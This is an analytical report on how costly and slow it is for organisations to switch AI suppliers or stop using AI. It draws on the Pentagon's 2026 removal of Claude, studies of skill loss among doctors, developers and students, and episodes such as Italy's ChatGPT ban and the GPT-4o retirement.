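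In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing. With a switching cost of 9, the vendor's efforts reduce it to 37 percent. If rules on moving data lower the switching cost to 1, the chance of harm falls to 27 percent, and adding a strong independent audit brings it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. The example suggests that making it easier to leave helps only so much, and that auditors who don't depend on either party can prevent harm that a locked-in customer can't.

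The authorities also have a way to make their threats more credible. *Let the Worst One Fail*, a study of bank rescues, accepts that a government can't refuse to help when the whole system is in danger. But the government can still choose which banks to help. If it supports the best-run banks and closes or merges the worst, every bank has a reason not to be among the worst. A regulator could treat AI companies the same way, stopping the least safe service while the others take over its customers. This would work only if the other services didn't have the same fault.

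Fines and liability for damage can also punish a company without shutting off its service. But a fine large enough to bankrupt the company could still end the service its users rely on.

### When dependence is worth it

The formula includes what users lose by stopping but not what they gained before then. Suppose the AI service saves the office $20 a day compared with its clerks. Over five years it would save $36,500, almost three times the withdrawal cost at the end. Even if the office knew from the start that it would have to stop after five years, it could dismiss its clerks and still save money overall. Its clients might not benefit, because the office keeps the savings while they bear the risk of a leak. Keeping the clerks as insurance would have cost money every year, and the office might never have needed them.

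The formula also treats every part of the work as equally valuable. When Victorian almond growers had a third fewer hives than they needed, they seem to have lost far less than a third of their crop. An office with a few clerks would deal with the urgent claims first, so its early losses might be smaller than the formula predicts. Later losses might be larger if clients who have waited three months for their money leave for good. And if the replacement never works as well as the AI service did, losses will continue after day *T*, which the formula does not include.

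Fallback capacity is the hardest quantity to know, because an office that relies on AI every day doesn't see what its clerks can still do without it. A manager might guess that they could handle half the claims, which would put the withdrawal cost at $9,000 for a 180-day delay. If they could handle only a fifth, it would be $14,400.

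## How hard is it to replace one AI supplier with another?

An office unhappy with its AI service will usually try another company's before it considers giving up AI. The best record of such a switch comes from the US Department of Defense, which spent about seven months of 2026 removing Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The department kept using AI throughout, so the case is evidence about dependence on a supplier rather than on AI itself.

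### Four contracts and one approved model

An AI supplier with a contract may still be months away from being able to do the work. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to its AI office (CDAO, 2025). But in early March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

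By then the two sides were in dispute because Anthropic wanted explicit bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth gave the department six months to phase Claude out. He also barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, though the department later narrowed this to their defence work.

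In August a San Francisco judge struck down one of the two legal designations behind the ban but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the other designation in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

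### What stood in the way

Replacing the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but rebuilding what people have attached to it is slow. A March Reuters story, carried by Air Force Times, describes how much they had attached.

Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. It used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (sequences of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the department, developers had built agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps, to sift large amounts of data, and they expected to lose these agents when the model changed. Some staff went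 back to searching datasets by hand in Excel.

A replacement also needs security approval before it can run on a military network. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on a military network takes many months.

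Many of the people who had to switch didn't want to. Some staff put it off because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Contractors wondered whether to switch permanently or make it easy to switch back quickly. So some of the delay happened because people thought the ban might not last. They would probably have moved faster if Claude had caused a disaster.

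Contractors also had trouble finding out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reports that software companies build on each other's products, so a user can't always tell which applications rely on Anthropic. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer quoted in Alper's (2026) *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, said a contractor may struggle to show that its software contains no open-source code from the company. An insurance office that cancelled its AI contract could have the same problem if its accounting software kept sending data to the same model.

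### A deadline that moved

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. An almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September.

Passing the order down took much of that time. The Air Force didn't issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had passed, its research laboratory wrote to contractors, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove all the products by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the September deadline from this letter had 54 days left.

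Under the March memo, units could also apply to keep Claude past the deadline for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. Turner expected a flurry of requests. But the memo also required officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. The department therefore most wanted Claude removed from the systems with the best case for an exemption. Officials in New South Wales had a similar problem with almond growers, who needed hives most urgently but whose orchards were the riskiest places to send them.

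Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research, said that about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved to other models by 10 September and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean news story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). That story gives the delay as about two months, but 5 October was only 39 days after the original deadline.

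### Months, not years

The department missed its target, but it finished in well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had estimated for certification alone. His estimate may be reasonable for a new system. Maven kept much of its existing software and changed the model inside it, and a department in a hurry can speed up its own approvals.

The switch took months and not years mainly because other companies could do the work. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and by September people using Maven had tried both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often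 gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither was describing the results of a test, so it's hard to know whether the department lost any quality by switching.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems. The official blamed the difference on restrictions in GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. A better model with the same restrictions might not have helped much.

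The phase-out also kept the cost down, because Claude kept working while engineers prepared its replacements. In the formula for withdrawal cost, *T*, the time without a working service, was close to zero for many tasks, and most of the remaining cost was *R*, the cost of putting the replacement in place. A sudden stop would have been much harder. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran and AI was doing work that used to take days.

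The military was still using Claude in that war after it had officially declared the company a risk. Seven months is a reasonable time to take to leave a supplier over contract terms, but it would be a very long time to keep using a model with a dangerous fault. The case shows that a large organisation can change suppliers when it has time to prepare, but not that it can stop using one immediately.

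Michael concluded that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it. Its four contracts had given it a choice of sellers in July 2025, but to switch at short notice it would have needed a second model already approved and running on the classified networks.

### What a user has to do again

Most of the cost of switching AI suppliers lies outside the model. People refine prompts by trial and error to suit one model, and the same prompts may work badly with another. Some customers also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and they usually have to repeat this with the new supplier's model. The insurance office would have to move its records of past claims and connect the new AI to its databases and email.

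Staff have to learn what kinds of mistakes the new system makes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much, worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's typical errors while its replacement makes different ones. People who built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best lose the most.

The office has to test the new model even if it is better on average, because it may be worse at some task that matters. Passing the tests once isn't enough either. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, points out that an AI system can give different outputs for identical inputs, so firms need continuing checks that ordinary software doesn't require.

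Suppose the office has 40 automated workflows. Connecting each one to the new model takes one day, checking it against old claims takes three, and a day's work costs $500. The switch costs 40 × 4 × $500, or $80,000. If the office had already been using routing software, which sends requests to any of several models through a common interface, and this removed all the reconnection work, it would save $20,000 but still spend $60,000 on testing. These numbers are invented, but testing is a large part of the reason that replacing a model safely can take months, even when the switch itself takes minutes.

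Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expects routing software to lower switching costs over time. This software helps least when a product depends on something only one model has, such as an unusual feature or the ability to take in very long documents. AI coding agents could lower switching costs further by rewriting code and generating tests, both of which Klotz lists among their abilities. The new supplier's model could then do much of the work of replacing the old one. That would make it easier to change suppliers, but not to stop using AI.

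Smaller organisations may also find it easier to start replacing a supplier. An investor quoted in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* said that within days of the order, ten start-ups that work with the department had stopped using Claude for defence and were replacing it. They probably had fewer approvals to obtain, and they depended on the department's business.

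### Models that a user can keep

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Users can then run this "open-weight" model on their own or rented computers, and the developer can't cut off their access. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that governments should prefer such models for this reason. A government that holds the weights doesn't have to worry about a seller's rules or finances.

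Grogan also wrote in March 2026 that open models had caught up with the best closed ones for most tasks. In May, Klotz judged that open models still lagged behind the leading commercial ones and that firms running a model on their own computers tend to get improvements later.

An insurance office can assess claims without the newest model, so a short lag would hardly affect it. The lag could matter a great deal to a company whose attackers use the newest models. Both would also need enough computing power to run a large model, which an office that has always bought AI as a service may not have.

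As Klotz notes, a user that holds a model's weights still depends somewhat on the developer, presumably because it will want newer versions. The choice of developers may also be narrow. According to Grogan, the leading open-weight reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions, which some Western governments might not accept as suppliers.

Downloading a model protects the user from being cut off, but it also makes the model harder for an authority to withdraw. Anthropic can close a customer's account, but nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from outside. A regulator would have to find every company that runs the model, including those that got it inside another company's product. The Pentagon had trouble finding everywhere its contractors used Claude, even though it could order them to report it.

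Removing a popular downloaded model from a whole economy could take much longer than the Pentagon's seven months, because no one would have a list of its users and many of them might have to switch to a more expensive service.

### Will the models become interchangeable?

Grogan thinks AI models are becoming a commodity, like fuel or grain. Their developers train mostly on public text, and many of the methods are in published reports, so rivals can copy them. He expects the profits to move to companies that build applications on top of the models. The US government's experience fits his view fairly well. The government excluded the developer of the only model on its classified systems and found other developers to do the work.

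Klotz takes a more cautious version of the same view. He considers dependence on an AI supplier less binding than dependence on traditional business software, because a company that writes its own software with AI still owns the code and can take it to another supplier, and several suppliers offer comparable models. But he expects sellers of traditional business software to add AI features that make it harder to leave. If the insurance office buys a finished claims system with a model built in, it may be locked in to the system's seller even when the model could easily be replaced.

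Besanson argues that a customer can depend on one supplier even in a market with several, because the customer's data and tools fit only that supplier's model. He also analyzes an AI company that sells other software firms access to its AI and competes with them. The company can win customers for its own product by giving those firms slower or more limited service, but it loses access fees if they leave. In this analysis, the more readily firms leave, the less the company gains by giving them worse service.

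Besanson adds that a company may reserve its most capable model for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Competition among generally available models wouldn't remove those partners' advantage. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) also expects new forms of lock-in, because AI is taking over software production. On this view, a country that can't develop and check software without foreign AI has a bigger problem than choosing a supplier.

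These papers rely mostly on theory, and none measures how long customers take to switch. The model that the Pentagon could replace within months sat on top of existing software and, in Kahn's description, worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting freely. Developers had built some agents by then and expected to lose them, among other things. As organisations hand longer tasks to agents, they will have more to rebuild and test when they change suppliers, so switching could become harder even as the models become more alike.

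### Three sellers and hundreds of beekeepers

Besanson counts three major suppliers of AI models to businesses: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Almond growers can choose among at least hundreds of beekeepers, so a grower who dislikes one's terms can probably find another who offers different ones.

A customer with so few AI companies to choose from may find that they all want similar terms. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its conditions, and OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use. After protests from the public and its own staff, OpenAI quickly added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had asked for, according to Scientific American.

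AI customers are better off than growers in another respect. A beekeeper who has rented out every hive can't produce more in February, so growers scrambled for bees in early 2025 even though they had many sellers. An AI company with enough chips can serve a new customer by running more copies of its model, so switching between a few AI companies with spare capacity may be easier than switching between hundreds of beekeepers who have no hives left.

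Having few sellers matters more each time a customer rules one out. The Pentagon had contracts with four AI suppliers in 2025 and is now willing to use three of them. If it fell out with another, it would have two left, plus any open-weight models it trusted.

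## Are people losing the ability to do the work without AI?

When the Pentagon removed Claude, other AI models took over most of its work. If a fault or a court order stopped all such models at once, the main substitute would be human labour. How much of the work people could do would then determine *f*, the fallback capacity in the formula for withdrawal cost.

People who worry about losing the ability to work without AI may mean several things. In the insurance office, the clerks might still be able to assess claims by hand but hate the idea. They might be badly out of practice. The office might have stopped training new clerks, so the skill is lost as the old ones retire. Or the office's software might have changed so much that nobody there knows how it decides a claim. It matters which of these is happening, because a reluctant clerk can start right away, while a new one may take years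 to train.

### Developers who don't want to work without AI

The clearest evidence of reluctance comes from programmers. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second study with newer tools, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, worked on more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI.

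In February 2026 METR announced that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers than before had refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

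METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers who would work without AI for $150 presumably wouldn't for $50. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI and that the lower pay probably contributed, but the study can't separate the two effects.

In METR's repeat study, returning developers finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI and new ones 4 percent faster, though both margins of error include no effect. The measured effect is likely to be too small, because the tasks missing from the study were probably the ones where AI helps most. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) overstates what happened when it reports that METR couldn't repeat its study because developers refused to participate.

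These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most of them must have learned to program before AI could do much of it for them. They would presumably go back to writing code by hand if they had to. Their reluctance to work without AI is a reason to expect opposition to a shutdown, but it is little evidence of whether they could cope with one.

People who lost none of their skill would still get much less done without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Without AI, the developer would do such tasks at only 10 percent of the speed.

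The same can happen in the insurance office. Suppose ten clerks assess 1,000 claims a week with AI and could assess 300 without it. Their fallback capacity is then 30 percent. If each clerk's unaided output drops by a fifth, fallback capacity falls to 24 percent. If the clerks keep all their skill but a better AI service doubles their output with AI to 2,000 claims, fallback capacity falls to 15 percent.

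### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before and after the software arrived.

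Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the clinics were also much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study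 looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

Two other results in the paper make loss of skill less convincing as the only explanation. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A change in workload or in the mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without the software, although doctors who looked less carefully would also find fewer adenomas with its help. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, about as often as before, at roughly six per 100 examinations.

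In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort watching every frame and more on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They argue that this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

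A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested the hypothesis more directly. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. After it was withdrawn, they did about as well as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

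The Norwegian doctors showed no loss or gain in skill, but the trial was small enough to miss a modest loss. Its margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. The software also gave them no measurable help, so they may never have come to rely on it. The two studies suggest that experienced doctors don't quickly become much worse at finding polyps, but they don't cover what happens after five or ten years. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a wider review of AI in diagnosis, also concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is.

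### People who are still learning

Using AI could cause experienced doctors to lose skills, and it may keep students from ever acquiring them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which several hundred people solved fraction problems online. After an easy pretest, some of them had an AI assistant for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 71 percent of those three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked without AI throughout. An earlier version of the experiment found a gap of 17 percentage points, but the researchers had probably kept more weak students in the AI group by mistake.

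The results varied with how people used the assistant. Most said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65 percent of the last three problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, and those who had ignored the assistant solved 89 percent. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

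The people who asked for answers had practised fractions less, not forgotten them in 15 minutes, and some may have lost patience when the help disappeared. Their pay didn't depend on getting questions right, so part of the gap may be reluctance to work without AI, as with METR's developers.

Other trials lasted longer or used more realistic work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who used AI while learning a new code library scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about it. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage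 points lower than the rest.

Even these results concern a single course or library, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Fan says that no study yet supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials that measure learning are small, and the companies that can see millions of conversations with AI don't test what their users can do without it.

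An employer or teacher who judges people by their work with AI will probably overestimate what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people did worse once AI was removed than their scores with it had predicted. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds something similar in online mathematics courses. After ChatGPT appeared, students' scores on problems that AI can easily solve fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. Anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would think that students were getting better at solving these problems alone.

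### Fewer computing students

A profession also loses skill when too few newcomers replace the people who retire. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at American four-year colleges and 12.3 percent at two-year colleges in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment, however, rose by 0.6 percent, and enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges.

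The figures are preliminary because only about 46 percent of institutions had reported (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*), and the data don't show why students chose as they did. The fall may reflect fear that AI will take programming jobs, but it also follows a long boom. According to MarketWatch (2026), the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in one year. That is still almost twice as many as in 2015. Graduate computing programmes shrank by 10.4 percent, but new limits on federal loans to graduate students took effect in the same year.

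One smaller intake of students has little effect on the number of people who can program. If people work in computing for 40 years and yearly intakes are normally the same size, one intake that is 12 percent smaller reduces the workforce by 0.3 percent. The loss becomes serious only if small intakes continue for a decade or more, or if the graduates have learned less.

Falling demand for beginners could keep the intakes small. Fan cites two studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. These firms may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so AI isn't necessarily the cause. If AI is the cause, fallback capacity would suffer later, because people learn much of what they know in junior jobs. In the insurance office, new clerks used to start with simple claims for broken windows and work up to disputed house fires. If AI handles all the simple claims, the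 office has no cheap way to train clerks to judge the disputed ones.

Firms also have a weak incentive to keep training beginners, who can take their skills to a competitor. Each firm may therefore prefer to hire experienced people trained elsewhere, which works only as long as someone still trains beginners.

### Code that its authors don't remember

An office could keep all its skilled people and still be unable to work without AI if nobody understands its systems. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this kind of problem "capability debt", in which an organisation saves money on staff now and later lacks the people to maintain its systems. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't measure the size of the debt.

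The nearest measurements are of individuals. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants wrote code with AI and 26 without. The AI group got better marks, averaging 0.89 out of 1 against 0.69, but immediately afterwards only 48 percent could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85 percent of the other group. At a later test, 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the other group.

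Remembering a line of code is a poor test of understanding, because a programmer who has to fix a program can open the file and read it. But people who have never worked through the program will take longer to find the fault. A team's knowledge also depends on its documents, its tests and how often people review each other's code, and a study of students working alone can't measure any of these.

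The Next Web cites an April report by researchers at Singapore Management University, who found that AI-generated code can bring long-term maintenance costs. It also cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, a seller of code-review tools, which found 1.7 times as many problems in AI's contributions to open-source projects as in human ones. Both findings concern the quality of the code. Bad code is harder to understand, but a team may also lose its understanding of good code.

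Organisations lose track of their software even without AI. Many run old programs whose developers left long ago, and the Pentagon's contractors had trouble finding out which of their products contained Claude. AI can help by explaining unfamiliar code, but a team that relies on those explanations will miss them if the AI goes away.

Withdrawing AI would not stop the programs it has already written. If an insurance office uses an AI model to read each claim, a shutdown stops the work that day. But if it uses an ordinary program that AI wrote last year, the program keeps running, and the office has a problem only when the program breaks or the law on claims changes. That gives the office some time to find someone who can learn the code.

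### The case for "AI lock-in"

In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues combine several of these worries under the term "AI lock-in". They use it to mean that excessive reliance on AI erodes people's skills, leaves them less able to function independently and makes whole systems vulnerable if AI becomes unavailable or compromised. This is broader than the usual economic meaning of lock-in. They argue that AI lock-in is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and their scenarios range from one person's loss of skill to the failure of national infrastructure.

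The evidence best supports the claim about individuals, but mostly for learners, who tend to learn less when they let AI do their exercises. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have comes largely from the Polish study, and the Norwegian trial didn't confirm its finding. Falling enrolment and junior hiring are consistent with Kim and colleagues' claim about societies, but both may have other causes.

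They also say that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make the threat much worse. That is plausible, because a sudden cut-off leaves no time to train anyone. The damage would depend on how much of the work people could still do, which nobody has measured for a whole country.

The warning that dependence on AI could become irreversible is the hardest to accept, because people can relearn skills, whereas a wild insect population may never return to an orchard.

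### How long would it take to relearn?

People have given up many skills without regretting it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in *Communications of the ACM*, mentions that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to scribes and copyists. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilot, which people learned to trust. The Polish researchers reply that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

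Losing archers did no lasting harm because no army later had to give up its guns. Losing a skill does harm only if people might need it again, so the comparison with archers is less reassuring the more likely people are to have to stop using AI. Calculators are safe to depend on because they are simple, cheap and unlikely to all fail in the same week, but a few AI models that millions of people use for very different work could fail together.

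AI can also make people better at working without it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools designed by students' own instructors raised scores on exams without AI by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough for a student in the middle of the class to overtake about one in eight classmates. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions improved students' performance in practice more than the ordinary version did, and it did no detectable harm to their exam results.

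These results show that AI doesn't have to weaken people's skills, but teachers or researchers designed the tools involved for learning. In the fractions experiment, where people could choose how to use AI, 61 percent of those who had it mainly asked it for answers. An office buying software to process claims will probably also choose software that gives answers.

None of these studies follows people who have lost a skill until they regain it, so *T*, the time until a replacement works, has not been measured for workers who need retraining after years of using AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate that a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. That is hard to believe, because children who start with no knowledge can become doctors in under 30 years if somebody is left to teach them.

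People who once had a skill can probably recover it much faster than they first learned it, so the time it takes to train newcomers is a rough upper limit on recovery time. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors each did around 100 of the trial's colonoscopies in about 11 months. At that pace, a doctor new to the procedure would need nearly a year to reach 100, the minimum for joining the trial, and about nine years to reach 1,000, the dividing line between less experienced and experienced doctors. The shorter time is probably more relevant, because the less experienced doctors were already finding polyps at least as often as the experienced ones, though in somewhat different patients. An American computing degree normally takes four years, so a college that admitted more students in response to a shutdown would have no extra graduates for four years.

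AI tutors could shorten these times if the shutdown affected only one faulty model or one use of AI, such as deciding claims. After a complete shutdown, the clerks would have to learn from people who still remember how to assess a claim, and there are fewer of those people each year.

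## What would it cost to shut AI services down?

AI services have so far stopped only briefly, and usually one at a time. Most of these interruptions happened because a company's equipment failed or the company retired a model. The main exception was in Italy, where an authority ordered a popular service to stop and economists measured what happened next.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had been available for about four months. The authority saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the chatbot. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

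Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made the first estimate of the damage from Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days, counting only releases, which are versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day only about 2.4 percent of the programmers published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The effect appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity didn't clearly change.

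A year later, the two economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, for over 36,000 users in Italy and three other countries. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with wrong answers that they couldn't spot. In a test they cite, ChatGPT answered 52 percent of 517 programming questions incorrectly.

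*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT lowered Italian programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent, as measured by the projects they started and the code they added. It also slowed their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. This longer study is probably the better guide to a lasting ban, since programmers can spend the first few days finishing work already begun. The two studies still disagree about beginners, who lost the most productivity in the longer one.

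The 6.4 percent is an average over all the Italian programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If half of them used it and only they were affected, users lost an average of 12.8 percent. They could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and could easily find software for getting round the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it made little difference.

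The ban probably worked partly because it cost Italy little. OpenAI had good reason to think the authority could keep ChatGPT out of the country indefinitely.

### A model that users wanted back

People may object to losing a service even if a better one replaces it the same day. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the company had underestimated how much the things users liked in GPT-4o mattered to them.

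When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it explained that some of these users had needed more time to move their work to another model and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By then OpenAI had made newer models friendlier, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share was probably higher among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought the model back for paying customers.

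OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still reach it through the company's programming interface. Some users responded by building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This second removal went ahead as planned, probably because users had had six months to get used to the alternatives.

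### When the servers fail

Late on 9 June 2025, California time, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network. The company took more than 15 hours to recover fully, partly because it had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly. OpenAI reported that, at the worst point, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and about 25 percent of requests from other companies' software failed. Even if 35 percent of requests had failed throughout, the disruption would have been equivalent to less than five and a half hours of complete shutdown.

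On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services had outages that overlapped. Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 GMT and Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT followed at 14:43. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the effects on Claude had ended by 16:16, and that some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. All three were disrupted at the same time for about an hour and a half at most. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google didn't confirm a fault.

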